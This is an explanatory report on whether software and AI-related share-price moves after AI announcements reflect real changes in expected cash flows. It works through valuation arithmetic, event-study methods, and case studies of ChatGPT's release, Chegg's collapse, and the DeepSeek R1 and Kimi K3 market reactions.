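# Do Software Share Prices That Move on AI Announcements Reflect Real Cash Flows?

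## How a share price can fall while profit forecasts rise

In the winter of 2025–26, the shares of large American software companies fell by about a quarter as investors began to fear that artificial intelligence would hurt the software business. But analysts' profit forecasts for the same companies were at a record high in February 2026.

Many of these companies sell software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent by subscription over the internet. Subscriptions tend to renew, so investors have long valued SaaS companies on the cash they expect them to earn many years from now. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, announcements by AI developers have repeatedly moved these shares within hours, well before any lost customers could show up in the companies' accounts. Such a move may reflect a real change in the cash the companies will earn, a change in the return investors demand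 for holding risky shares, or just a change of mood.

Dhillon (2026) reported in *Software Sell-Off*, a note for the data company LSEG, that the S&P 500's software group was 26.8% below its high of the past year. Yet the consensus forecast (the average of analysts' published estimates) for the group's profits over the next twelve months was at a record high. Dhillon asked whether the sell-off had overshot or whether analysts were too slow to cut their estimates. It is also arithmetically possible for a share to lose a third of its value without any published forecast being wrong.

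### The arithmetic of a share's value

A share entitles its owner to part of the cash a company will generate from now on. Investors value a dollar promised for later below a dollar today, so they shrink each future amount by the discount rate, the yearly return they require for waiting and for bearing risk. Nobody can forecast year by year for ever. Beyond some horizon analysts lump all remaining cash flows into one figure, the terminal value. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) gives the standard formula, which with a horizon of ten years reads:

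V = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + … + CF₁₀/(1 + r)¹⁰ + TV/(1 + r)¹⁰

Here V is the value today, CF₁ the cash flow expected next year, r the discount rate and TV the terminal value as of year ten. If cash flow grows at a constant rate g after year ten, then TV = CF₁₁/(r − g), which is valid only if r is greater than g.

A hypothetical company expects a cash flow of 100 next year, growing by 10% a year through year ten and by 3% a year afterwards. Investors require a return of 9% a year. The cash flow reaches 236 in year ten, and the first ten years of cash flows are worth 956 today. The terminal value, which covers all cash flows after year ten, is 242.9/0.06 = 4,048 in year ten, or 1,710 today. The company is therefore worth 2,666 today. The first three years account for about 10% of that value and the terminal value for about 64%.

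Now suppose investors conclude that AI will make the company's cash flow shrink by 2% a year after year ten. The forecasts for the next ten years stay the same, but the company's value drops by 31%. Raising the discount rate from 9% to 11.35% while keeping the original growth rates lowers the value by the same amount.

| Case (figures rounded) | Years 1–3 | Years 4–10 | After year 10 | Value today | Change |
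|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 278 | 678 | 1,710 | 2,666 | |
| Growth after year ten of −2% instead of 3% | 278 | 678 | 887 | 1,844 | −31% |
| Discount rate of 11.35% instead of 9% | 266 | 584 | 993 | 1,843 | −31% |

Someone who sees only the price cannot tell these two cases apart. Analysts' forecasts don't help much either, because they concentrate on the next two or three years. If analysts cut their forecasts for all three years by a tenth and nothing else changed, the company would lose 1% of its value. If it earned nothing for three years and then carried on as planned, it would lose 10%. The forward price-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by the profit per share forecast for the next twelve months, can therefore fall a long way even if profit forecasts don't change. In the example, the price falls from about 27 times next year's cash flow to about 18 times.

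The share price can also fall when investors are unsure whether the decline will happen. Suppose they see a 40% chance that the company will earn nothing after year ten, and otherwise expect the original path. The value then falls by about 26%, even though they still think the original path is more likely.

The example is not extreme. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to OpenAI and Anthropic, using a 15% discount rate. About three quarters of the calculated value comes from cash flows after year ten. If that terminal value were halved, the two companies would need about 63% more revenue in year ten to justify the same valuation.

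The formula uses a single long-run growth rate and a single discount rate. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* objects that a company changes its business through AI in stages, each of which may fail, and that one growth rate does not show the odds of each stage. Nor does one discount rate reflect how risk rises early in the process and falls once the company has reached a milestone. The formula also gives no value to management's freedom to expand, delay or abandon a project. A software company that could turn AI to its own advantage has that freedom, so a calculation like the one above may overstate its loss.

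### Cash-flow news and discount-rate news

The two falls in the table correspond to the two parts into which economists split an unexpected return. Cash-flow news is a change in expected future cash, and discount-rate news a change in required returns. The split goes back to Campbell and Shiller, in *The Dividend-Price Ratio and Expectations of Future Dividends and Discount Factors*, who turned the present-value formula into a simple sum. For the ratio of a share's price P to its yearly dividend D, the usual form is:

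log(P/D) = constant + Σ ρʲ⁻¹ E[dividend growth in year j] − Σ ρʲ⁻¹ E[return in year j]

The sums run over all future years, and E marks an expectation. The factor ρ is slightly below one and gives distant years less weight. For a share that costs 25 times its dividend, it is about 0.96. The relation is a close approximation derived from the definition of a return, so it holds whatever investors believe, as long as they do not expect the ratio to explode. An unexpected price change must come from a change in expected growth or expected returns.

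How long a change lasts matters more than its size in any one year. With ρ at 0.96, a one-percentage-point increase in the required return lowers the price by about 1% if it lasts a single year and by roughly a fifth if it is permanent.

Whether investors recover their loss also depends on what caused the fall. If the company has lost cash to a competitor, the formula gives no reason to expect the price to recover. After a rise in required returns, the shares are cheap relative to their cash and holders earn more each year, but the recovery is slow. In the worked example, an investor who earns 11.35% a year instead of 9% needs about seventeen years to make up a 31% loss. A rebound within weeks must have another cause, such as new information, a drop in required returns or the correction of a mistake.

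Economists disagree about whether share prices move mainly on news about cash flows or news about discount rates. Cochrane (2011) wrote in *Discount Rates* that economists had once attributed swings in price-dividend ratios to expected cash flows, but that all of the variation now seemed to correspond to discount rates. The main evidence is that high prices relative to dividends have usually been followed by low returns rather than fast dividend growth. If investors forecast rationally, they must have expected the low returns and accepted them.

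In *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations*, Delao and Myers (2021) measured expectations without assuming they were rational, using analysts' dividend and earnings forecasts for the S&P 500 and surveys of the returns that finance chiefs and others expected. Expected growth accounted for at least 93% of the variation in the price-dividend ratio and at least 63% of the variation in the price-earnings ratio. Expected returns hardly moved, and if anything rose a little when prices were high. The growth forecasts were predictably too optimistic when prices were high and too pessimistic when they were low. The price movements that Cochrane attributed to changing discount rates can therefore also be explained by repeated errors in forecasting cash flows.

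The software slump of 2026 looks unusual against these results. From 1976 to 2015, earnings forecasts for the next two years alone accounted for 64% of the variation in the index's price-earnings ratio. Prices and short-term forecasts normally rose and fell together, but in early 2026 software prices fell while forecasts rose. An index of 500 companies is an imperfect guide to one industry under a specific threat, but the record suggests that investors were reacting to something outside the usual forecasting horizon.

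Cash-flow news matters more for single companies. Vuolteenaho (2002), in *What Drives Firm-Level Stock Returns?*, estimated that for a typical share the variance of cash-flow news is more than twice that of discount-rate news. Discount-rate news is also highly correlated across companies, so when one software company's shares fall and similar companies' shares do not, lower expected cash flows are the more likely cause. When they all fall together, the cause is harder to infer, because a cheap AI substitute could also threaten the whole industry's cash flows.

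### Do prices move too much?

Prices may also move because of a sentiment shock, a change in investors' mood or attention that neither expected cash flows nor a justified change in risk explains. *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes* (Shiller, 1980) provides the classic evidence that something like this happens on a large scale, by comparing a century of American share prices with the dividends companies later paid.

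For each year, Shiller calculated an "ex-post rational price", p\*, which is what an investor would have paid if they had known all later dividends and discounted them at a constant rate. If the actual price p is the best possible forecast of p\*, then p\* = p + u, where u is the forecast error. A good forecaster's errors are unrelated to the forecast, since any pattern in them could be used to improve it. Therefore var(p\*) = var(p) + var(u), and p must vary less than p\*. In the data, prices instead swung between five and thirteen times too widely. The crash of 1929–32 is the starkest case, because real dividends on the broad index were substantially below trend in only four years of the Great Depression, by 10 to 25%.

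One reply is that required returns change, as Cochrane holds. Shiller had anticipated this and calculated that expected real returns would have had to range from about −4% to 13.5% a year to explain the broad index, which he thought implausible. Nobody can observe required returns directly, either, and some series of discount rates will fit any series of prices and dividends. An explanation of a share-price fall that relies on discount rates without separate evidence of them therefore cannot be refuted.

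Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2024), in *There Is No Excess Volatility Puzzle*, argue instead that news about cash flows can explain share price movements. They can account for American prices and dividends from 1929 to 2023 if investors keep receiving news about how large dividends will be in the long run relative to total consumption, and discount those dividends at a low rate. Their answer to Shiller's question, whether share prices move too much to be justified by later changes in dividends, is "not necessarily". Anghel and Caraiani (2021) reach an intermediate conclusion in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*.

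In a later essay, Shiller wrote that excess volatility seems to some observers to imply that prices change for no fundamental reason, only because of "animal spirits" or mass psychology. This is harder to infer for price moves on AI news than for ordinary market swings. Shiller's test uses the past variability of dividends to measure what investors could reasonably fear, but investors who sold software shares in 2026 feared a kind of event that is absent from the dividend record. Their fear might have been reasonable even if the event never happens. Still, the general finding of excess volatility is a reason not to assume that a large price move reflects a large change in future cash flows.

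### A new technology as a risk to the whole market

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) offers a reason why discount rates in particular should move when a technology like AI spreads. Its model has an "old economy", which produces nearly everything, and a tiny "new economy", which tries out an invention. Nobody knows whether the invention will raise or lower productivity, or by how much. Investors learn about its effect by watching the new economy, and the old economy adopts the technology permanently once the expected benefit is large enough to cover the cost and the risk.

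While the technology is used on a small scale, its risk is idiosyncratic, meaning that a failure hurts a few companies but has little effect on diversified investors. They require little extra return, so the new companies trade at high prices. As widespread adoption becomes more likely, everyone's wealth comes to depend on how well the technology works. The risk is now systematic. Investors cannot diversify it away, so they require higher returns in both the new and the old economy. Good news about the technology still raises expected cash flows, but in the model the higher discount rate eventually outweighs this effect and prices fall. Afterwards the episode looks like a bubble, although every investor behaved rationally.

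Pástor and Veronesi checked this against the internet boom, dating full adoption of the internet to 2002. Between 1997 and 2002, the volatility of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index tripled and its beta, which measures how strongly a share or index moves with the market, doubled. They found a similar pattern as railways spread before the American Civil War, with railway shares falling more than others up to 1857. FARFE, a foundation for financial research, gave the theory a $75,000 award, according to its *Press Release Announcing the Ninth Ross Prize*.

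Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and argue that the bubble is an artefact. It appears in the simple version, where the economy has only one chance to adopt the new technology, on a date fixed in advance. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, so risk jumps. If companies can adopt at any time, each piece of good news brings the expected adoption date slightly closer. Required returns then rise gradually, but the increase in expected cash flows outweighs this effect, so prices rise throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had reported that the two versions behave alike, but for the flexible version they showed only the ratio of market value to book value, which can fall while prices rise.

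The historical evidence also fits poorly with the theory, which requires a period when prices fall while profitability is still improving. Gutierrez and Ready found that internet companies' profitability collapsed along with their share prices. In the AI boom from October 2022 to December 2025, prices and profitability rose together. Gutierrez and Ready concede that nobody can precisely calculate the probability of economy-wide adoption, so it is debatable when prices should have fallen.

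The theory is only partly useful for software companies. They belong to the model's old economy, and the model gives a reason for investors to require higher returns from them even if their own prospects have not changed. But it also predicts that shares in the new technology will fall further than the rest, which does not fit a slump that hits software and spares the companies building AI. The model also leaves out the loss of customers to AI that software investors say they fear, because its old companies adopt the invention and never lose customers to it.

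*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) describes a discount-rate effect that would divide the market in this way. Investors who worry that AI will displace their own labour buy AI shares as partial insurance, and accept a lower return on them. In the model, a 1% probability of a sudden displacement roughly doubles the price-dividend ratio of AI shares relative to others. By the same logic, a share that loses value when AI advances suddenly adds to these investors' risk, so they should want a higher return for holding it. Software shares could then fall on AI news by more than the loss of expected cash flows, even if all investors are rational.

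### How an event study works

Before drawing conclusions about a particular announcement, one has to know how much of the share's movement it caused. The standard tool for this is the event study, which compares how a share moved around a dated piece of news with how it would normally have moved.

The researcher first identifies when investors learned the news. An announcement made after the market closes is assigned to the next trading day. The researcher then sets an event window around that date, often three days, from the day before to the day after, to include the effects of leaks and slow reactions.

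The researcher then estimates how the share normally moves with the market by fitting the equation R = α + βM + error to earlier trading days, commonly half a year or more. R is the share's daily return, M is the daily return of a market index, α is the share's usual drift, and β (beta) is the share's sensitivity to the index. The abnormal return on a given day is the part of the actual return that this equation does not explain, R − (α + βM).

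Suppose a software share has a β of 1.2 and no drift. On the day of an AI announcement, the index falls by 1% and the share by 8%. The index accounts for 1.2 points of the fall, which leaves an abnormal return of −6.8%. If the abnormal returns on the days before and after are +0.3% and −0.9%, the cumulative abnormal return over the three days is −7.4%. Whether that is large depends on how much the share's abnormal return normally varies. If its standard deviation is 2% for one day, it is about 3.5% for three days, so −7.4% is a little over two standard deviations below zero. Chance alone would seldom produce a fall that large, but it could easily produce one of 3%.

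A group of comparable companies can replace the market index as a benchmark. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) sorted 31 companies into vendors of services for old computer systems, financial companies that rely heavily on such systems, and seven software and infrastructure companies as controls. It compared the first two groups with the controls around three dates. This shows whether the exposed companies did worse than the controls, but not whether the news moved the controls themselves, because the controls' average abnormal return is zero by definition.

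The choice of benchmark can create or hide a result. A broad technology index includes chipmakers that may gain from the same announcement, which would make the software companies' abnormal loss look bigger. An index of software companies makes the loss look smaller, because it subtracts any effect on the industry as a whole. Microsoft makes up roughly 55% of the S&P 500 software group by market value, according to Dhillon, so a study that uses that group as its benchmark mostly compares a company with Microsoft.

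Confounding news is anything else that moved the share price inside the window. A company may publish its results on the same day, a central bank may change its guidance, or a rival AI developer may release something too. A shorter window excludes more of this news but may miss part of the reaction. Shares in one industry also tend to fall together, so forty software companies whose shares fall on one date are not forty independent pieces of evidence. If investors expected the announcement, part of its effect is already in the price before the window opens.

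*Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) explains that event studies rely on prices reflecting an event at once, "given rationality in the marketplace". If the market is rational in this sense, an abnormal return measures the event's effect on a company's value; otherwise, it measures only how investors reacted. An event study can therefore establish that an AI announcement lowered a share price by 7%, but showing that the company is worth 7% less requires evidence from outside the event window.

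### Four tests for a price move

Four tests supply some of that evidence. The simplest is whether profit forecasts moved. If analysts cut their estimates soon after the price fell, and cite lost customers or weaker pricing, it becomes more likely that the fall reflected news about cash flows. But analysts also watch share prices, and may have cut their estimates because the price fell. Unchanged forecasts are hard to interpret because we would expect them after a sentiment shock, a rise in the discount rate, or a threat that would not reduce profits until year eleven, and also when analysts are slow to update.

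Researchers can also check whether the companies most exposed to AI lost the most value. A rise in required returns should hurt any company whose cash flows lie far in the future, whether or not AI threatens it. With the increase used in the worked example, a business already shrinking by 2% a year loses about 18% of its value, against 31% for the growing one. If software shares fall in line with how much of each company's business AI can replace, and shares elsewhere with equally distant cash flows do not fall, investors were distinguishing between companies by their exposure. If all software shares fall alike, the move looks more like indiscriminate selling. The comparison is only fair if the researcher ranks exposure before looking at the returns. Even a perfect ranking can't show whether the fall was the right size, since investors can identify the exposed companies and still mark their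 shares down too far. Exposed companies may also be the ones whose required returns have risen most, for the reason given in *Hedging the Singularity*.

If a share price recovers quickly without fresh news about the company, this suggests that a sentiment shock or forced selling caused the fall. But there is nearly always fresh news. If the price recovered because of new information, such as a strong quarter, a partnership with an AI developer or a disappointing rival product, the original fall may have been reasonable at the time. The longer the recovery takes, the more such news there is, and the weaker the evidence that the fall was a mistake. Nor does a lasting fall prove that investors were right, because a mistake can last for years if nothing forces them to correct it.

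The last test, and the one closest to the question of real cash flows, is whether later earnings confirmed the price move. The answer is clear if a company's sales collapse within two years of an announcement, unless another cause, such as a recession or bad management, explains the collapse equally well. Healthy earnings are harder to interpret. Three good years cover about a tenth of the value in the worked example and leave the terminal value untested. Management may also have kept profits up by cutting staff or rebuilding the product around AI, with costs that appear only later. And if investors had put the chance of ruin at two in five, the company's survival does not prove them wrong, because they already thought it more likely to survive than fail.

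## ChatGPT's release in 2022 and the collapse of Chegg

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next two weeks, American companies whose staff did a lot of work that a chatbot could speed up gained almost 5% in value relative to companies whose staff did little of it. Five months later Chegg, which sells study help to students, lost nearly half its value in a day after telling investors that it was gaining fewer new customers because of ChatGPT. Enough time has passed to compare both moves with what the companies earned afterwards.

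### From job tasks to share prices

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, ranked companies by how much of their employees' work a language model could speed up. They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, score each one using a guide adapted from earlier research. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. For example, adjusting a telemarketer's sales script scored 1, and connecting heating equipment scored 0.

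An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores. A company's score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by how many employees work in each. The employee counts came from a database of online career profiles. If half of a company's staff work in an occupation that scores 50% and half in one that scores 10%, the company scores 30%. The average for 2,518 listed companies was 35%, and most scored fairly close to that. Among the largest companies, IBM and the accounting-software maker Intuit scored high, while Starbucks, Walmart and Tesla scored low.

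The researchers then sorted the companies into five portfolios by score, giving larger companies more weight within each. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the most exposed portfolio returned over 0.4 percentage points a day more than the least exposed. The gap was about as large when they compared companies only within the same industry.

All of this comes from one window of eleven trading days, so other news, for example about interest rates, could have favoured office-based companies over shops and restaurants. In a later version of the paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) put the gap at 0.44% a day after adjusting for the market, and at 0.35% after also adjusting for four other characteristics that tend to move share prices, such as company size. The gap was 0.38% without the technology sector. They found no significant gap just before or just after the window, which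 makes another cause less likely but does not rule it out, since this was only one event.

Investors' first response to ChatGPT was thus very different from the software slump of 2026. Publishing, which includes software publishers in the official US industry classification, gained value, as did information and computing. Finance and transport lost value.

### Cheaper staff and cheaper rivals

A company's labour exposure is the extent to which AI can do or speed up its employees' work. Its product exposure is the extent to which AI raises or lowers demand for what it sells. Companies with labour exposure can usually expect lower costs. Product exposure made the chip designer Nvidia richer, but other companies may lose customers to a cheaper substitute.

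AI could cut a software company's wage bill, because programmers are among the occupations with the highest labour scores. But the same tools let a new competitor write a similar product with fewer programmers, and some customers may write their own. Suppose a software company has revenue of 100, a payroll of 50 and other costs of 30, so its profit is 20. If AI saves a fifth of the payroll, profit rises to 30. If competitors with the same tools then force prices down by 10%, profit falls back to 20. If prices fall by 20%, profit is only 10, though the company's labour score is the same in all these cases.

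Eisfeldt and colleagues tried to separate labour exposure from product exposure by adding four measures of product exposure to their analysis. For the first, they used a language model to classify whether each company's products enabled or incorporated generative AI, based on the company's description of its business. The others were a count of AI-related words in the same descriptions, a Goldman Sachs list of companies likely to profit from AI soon, and the share of employees with AI skills. Three of the four were associated with higher returns. With all four included, a company one standard deviation above average in labour exposure still gained 1.4 percentage points more over the two weeks, compared with 1.7 points without them.

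This shows that the gains were not just a rally in companies that sell AI. But all four measures are designed to identify companies that are likely to benefit from AI, and none identifies a company whose customers could use ChatGPT instead of its product. The study therefore provides little evidence about the kind of product exposure that worries software investors. The closest result is in the 2023 version, where the more exposed companies in real estate, rental and leasing did worse than the less exposed ones. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest that new entrants might displace the more exposed companies.

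Their explanation for the overall gain also requires companies to keep the savings rather than lose them to employees through higher wages or to customers through lower prices. In support, they cite research that finds weak competition in American product markets. They also found that labour exposure raised share prices more at companies with a lot of their own data, which a newcomer cannot easily copy, and established software companies would need the same protection.

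### Did profits follow?

Profit forecasts moved in the same direction as prices. In the six months after the release, analysts raised their forecasts of 2023 earnings per share by 2.6% more for a company one standard deviation above average in exposure than for an average one. The equivalent increases for 2024 and 2025 were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but analysts also raised their long-term growth forecasts by more for more exposed companies. Their revenue forecasts did not change significantly, which suggests they expected lower costs. By a rough calculation, the new forecasts justified a 6.7% increase in value, about four times the price increase in the two weeks. But analysts revised their forecasts after prices moved, so they may partly have followed the market.

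Exposed companies' shares had gained the most, and their lead grew to more than 9% by the end of March 2023. Part of that lead came from a second rise before the release of GPT-4, a more capable model, so new information had arrived since the first gain.

Later profits partly support the price move. Through the third quarter of 2024, a company one standard deviation above average in exposure increased its quarterly gross profit by an extra 0.13% of its assets, though revenue again showed no significant change. The price move therefore passes all four tests to some degree, but less than two years of modest extra profit cannot show that investors valued cash flows in the distant future correctly.

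The later version also argues that the profits came from replacing labour. Employers cut job postings by more in exposed occupations, and the effect was strongest where AI could do an occupation's core tasks, such as correcting errors in proofreading. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of “Generative AI and Firm Values”*, pointed out that the scoring may partly build in this conclusion, because it is based on whether AI lets someone do the same task in less time, which tends to pick out work where AI can replace people. Dessaint also noticed that the estimates imply a loss of value for a company whose exposure comes entirely from supplemental tasks, where AI should make employees more productive without replacing them. This is hard to explain, but such a company is an extreme case, because supplemental tasks account for only 23% of the exposure in the average exposed occupation.

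More recent work casts doubt on whether employing people in jobs exposed to AI shows which companies' shares gain from it over a longer period. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how strongly each company's shares moved with weekly growth in the use of AI models between January 2024 and April 2026. They consider their results around model releases similar to those for ChatGPT. But they also used share prices to infer which occupations investors linked to gains from AI, and existing scores of occupational exposure explained less than 2% of the differences between occupations. Occupations heavy in non-routine analytical work, which scored high in the ChatGPT study, were linked to smaller gains. Both studies can be right, because a share's reaction to one announcement can differ from how it moves with AI use over time.

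### Chegg

Chegg began as a textbook rental company and later earned most of its money from student subscriptions to worked solutions and expert help. Its cash flows eventually confirmed the fall in its share price, which makes it a useful example even though it is not a business-software company.

On 1 May 2023, Chegg (2023) reported first-quarter revenue of $187.6 million, down 7% from a year earlier, and 5.1 million subscribers, down 5%. Chief executive Dan Rosensweig told investors that ChatGPT had had no noticeable effect early in the year, but that student interest in it had jumped since March and "we now believe it's having an impact on our new customer growth rate". Chegg was still retaining existing subscribers at a high rate. Management forecast only the next quarter because it could no longer predict further ahead with confidence. It expected revenue of $175–178 million, while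 analysts had expected $193.6 million, according to InvestorPlace's *Why Is Chegg (CHGG) Stock Down 47% Today?* (2023).

The next day the shares fell 48%, as Publishers Weekly reported, from about $17.60 to just over $9. The new revenue forecast was only about 9% below analysts' expectations. A shortfall of that size in one quarter has very little effect on a company's value, so nearly all of the fall must have reflected fears about later years.

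Chegg did badly in those years. The table combines figures from *CHEGG, INC*, edgar.tools' compilation of company filings, with the breakdown in Chegg's annual report for 2025. Academic Services is Chegg's study-help business.

| Year | Revenue ($m) | Change | Gross profit ($m) | Academic Services revenue ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 776 | | 521 | |
| 2022 | 767 | −1% | 570 | |
| 2023 | 716 | −7% | 490 | 639 |
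| 2024 | 618 | −14% | 437 | 544 |
| 2025 | 377 | −39% | 225 | 308 |

Chegg's revenue was $46.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 40% from a year earlier. The company blamed lower site traffic, fewer subscribers and wider use of generative AI, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026), and Rosensweig said AI had "hit our business hard". By the middle of 2025, outside shareholders' stock was worth only $126 million (Chegg, *Form 10-K*, 2026). The share price was $1.01 at the end of June 2026 (FinancialContent, *Chegg, Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:CHGG) Stock Quote*, 2026) and had fallen to $0.68 by 3 November, which valued the whole company at about $74 million (StockStory, *Chegg’s (NYSE:CHGG) Q3 2026*, 2026).

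On the four tests, the fall in Chegg's share price appears to reflect news about cash flows. The company itself lowered its revenue forecast before the crash, so the lower forecast cannot be explained by analysts following the share price. The shares have not recovered. Between 2022 and 2025, revenue fell by half and gross profit by about 60%. A single company cannot show whether the most exposed companies fell furthest, but comparing Chegg's own businesses is a rough substitute. Revenue from study help, which a free chatbot can replace most directly, fell by 52% between 2023 and 2025, while revenue from language courses and job training fell by 11%.

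AI was probably not the only cause. Revenue had fallen slightly in 2022, and most of the 7% decline in early 2023 came before management noticed any effect from ChatGPT. Managers also have a reason to blame a new technology rather than their own decisions. But the slow decline before ChatGPT does not explain why the losses became so much steeper in 2024 and 2025.

Chegg had labour exposure too. By May 2023 management had announced CheggMate, a study assistant built with OpenAI's technology, and expected it to lower the cost of producing content and attract more students. The cost of providing Chegg's services fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025, but revenue fell more than twice as fast. The high retention rate that management emphasised did not protect the company either. Students leave university after a few years, so a study-help company that stops attracting new ones soon runs out of customers.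 Businesses can keep the same software for much longer, so a similar loss of new customers would take longer to show up in a software company's revenue.

Even the 48% fall turned out to be too small. Someone who bought the shares afterward and held them until November 2026 lost more than 90%. Halving the price in May 2023 was still reasonable if investors thought Chegg had about an even chance of survival.

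### Choosing cases with hindsight

Chegg is a well-known example because it collapsed, so it can't show how often such falls in share prices are justified. Suppose investors halve the share prices of twenty companies because each has about an even chance of being ruined by AI. If ten then fail and ten do well, the prices were about right on average. Yet investors would seem to have underreacted if a study covered only the failures, and overreacted if it covered only the survivors. A fair test would be to list every company when its shares fall sharply on fears about AI, and then follow all of them.

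Alphabet, Google's parent company, may be a counterexample to Chegg. After ChatGPT came out, many commentators expected chatbots to draw people away from web search, Google's main source of income. Alphabet's shares cost about $100 at the time. In late 2026 they cost about $279, according to the market prices shown alongside StockStory's report on Chegg. But Alphabet also develops some of the most capable AI models and rents out computing power, so its share price alone cannot show whether the fears about search were wrong. Like Chegg, Alphabet is also an example chosen with hindsight.

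## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: two model releases, two patterns of losses

Chegg sold study help that a chatbot could replace. A new AI model can also affect companies that make chips, rent out computing power or build AI into their own software, and it may help some while hurting others. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5% around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and by the same amount around the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. But Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell by 17.0% the first time and 4.6% the second. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, fell the most in July 2026, by 35.1%.

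These figures come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026), in which Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares the two episodes. Each model came from a Chinese developer, performed almost as well as the best American models and was open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Because the announcements were so similar, the difference in who lost money is a clue to what investors thought they had learned.

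### What the two developers announced

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. In mathematics and science, it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Software developers usually pay for a model by the token, which is a word or part of a word. R1's output tokens cost less than 4% as much as those of o1-preview, an early version of o1.

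| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **January 2025** | | |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 15.00 | 60.00 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| **July 2026** | | |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | 1.40 | 4.40 |

DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's underlying model at $5.576 million, not counting earlier research and trial runs. Outside estimates were $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Later analyses questioned DeepSeek's figures, but if those figures were even roughly right, advanced AI might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed.

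Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) described K3's performance as close to that of Fable 5 "at a fraction of the cost". K3's price per token understates what it cost to use, because K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Running a standard set of tests cost 57% less with K3 than with Fable 5 and 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but 3.4 times as much as with GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared.

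Taboga concludes that K3 was a near-frontier model "priced like one". That understates K3's discount of more than half against Fable 5, though the discount was far smaller than R1's. K3's average price across input and output was $2.30 per million tokens, a record for a Chinese model, compared with $0.90 for GLM-5.2, according to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* (2026).

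### What the losses suggest investors had learned

If investors learn that AI needs much less computing than they thought, they should mark down the companies that sell chips and mark up those that buy AI. If they learn only that one more developer offers a good model at roughly the going price, they have little reason to change their forecasts of chip sales, and the main losers should be developers with similar products.

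The losses of January 2025 fit the first description. Nvidia fell 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, which fell 3.0%. In July 2026 the index fell 3.1%, and Nvidia fell only 1.5 points more. MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, fell 17.1%, about half as much as Zhipu.

Taboga argues that customers buy a service rather than a model, so a company with its own distribution, computing capacity and customer relationships is less exposed to a new rival. Alibaba fell 0.7%, Tencent fell 1.3% and Xiaomi rose 3.9%, although all three develop open-weight models. Zhipu and MiniMax had no comparable businesses. However, Gordon lists Alibaba and Tencent among Moonshot's backers, so K3's success was not simply bad news for them.

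Zhipu's market value was HK$515 billion at the close on 17 July, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026), which implies a loss of about $36 billion over the two days. That loss exceeds the valuation of about $30 billion at which Moonshot was reportedly planning to list its shares. Zhipu's investors may have expected competition to reduce profits for every developer, or they may have been correcting an inflated price.

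Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, and Taboga has no prices for OpenAI or Anthropic from that time. R1 might therefore have hurt rival developers as badly as K3 did without the losses appearing in the data. The difference in Nvidia's losses does not have this problem, because its shares traded during both releases.

### The cloud owners

The large cloud companies are harder to classify because they both buy and sell computing power. A more efficient model makes their AI services cheaper to run, but customers may rent fewer machines. Analysts at Bank of America thought DeepSeek's advances would help Microsoft lower its computing costs, while Oracle, which rents out Nvidia's chips, could lose business. *Why DeepSeek is great news for Microsoft and software stocks* (McKenna, 2025) reported both views two days after the fall.

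| | Around R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Around K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |

No single explanation fits all six moves. Microsoft also owns a stake in OpenAI, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Amazon in both. K3 was challenging these American developers, and futures contracts tied to their expected share listings fell around its release, by 5.0% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Anthropic. The contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, possibly with few buyers and sellers, so Taboga warns against comparing them directly with ordinary shares.

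### Why investors reacted to DeepSeek a week late

DeepSeek released R1 on a Monday, and Nvidia's shares crashed a week later, on 27 January. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American App Store, as *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) recounts, and outside analysts had examined the model. DeepSeek had published the training cost even earlier, in a technical report on 27 December 2024.

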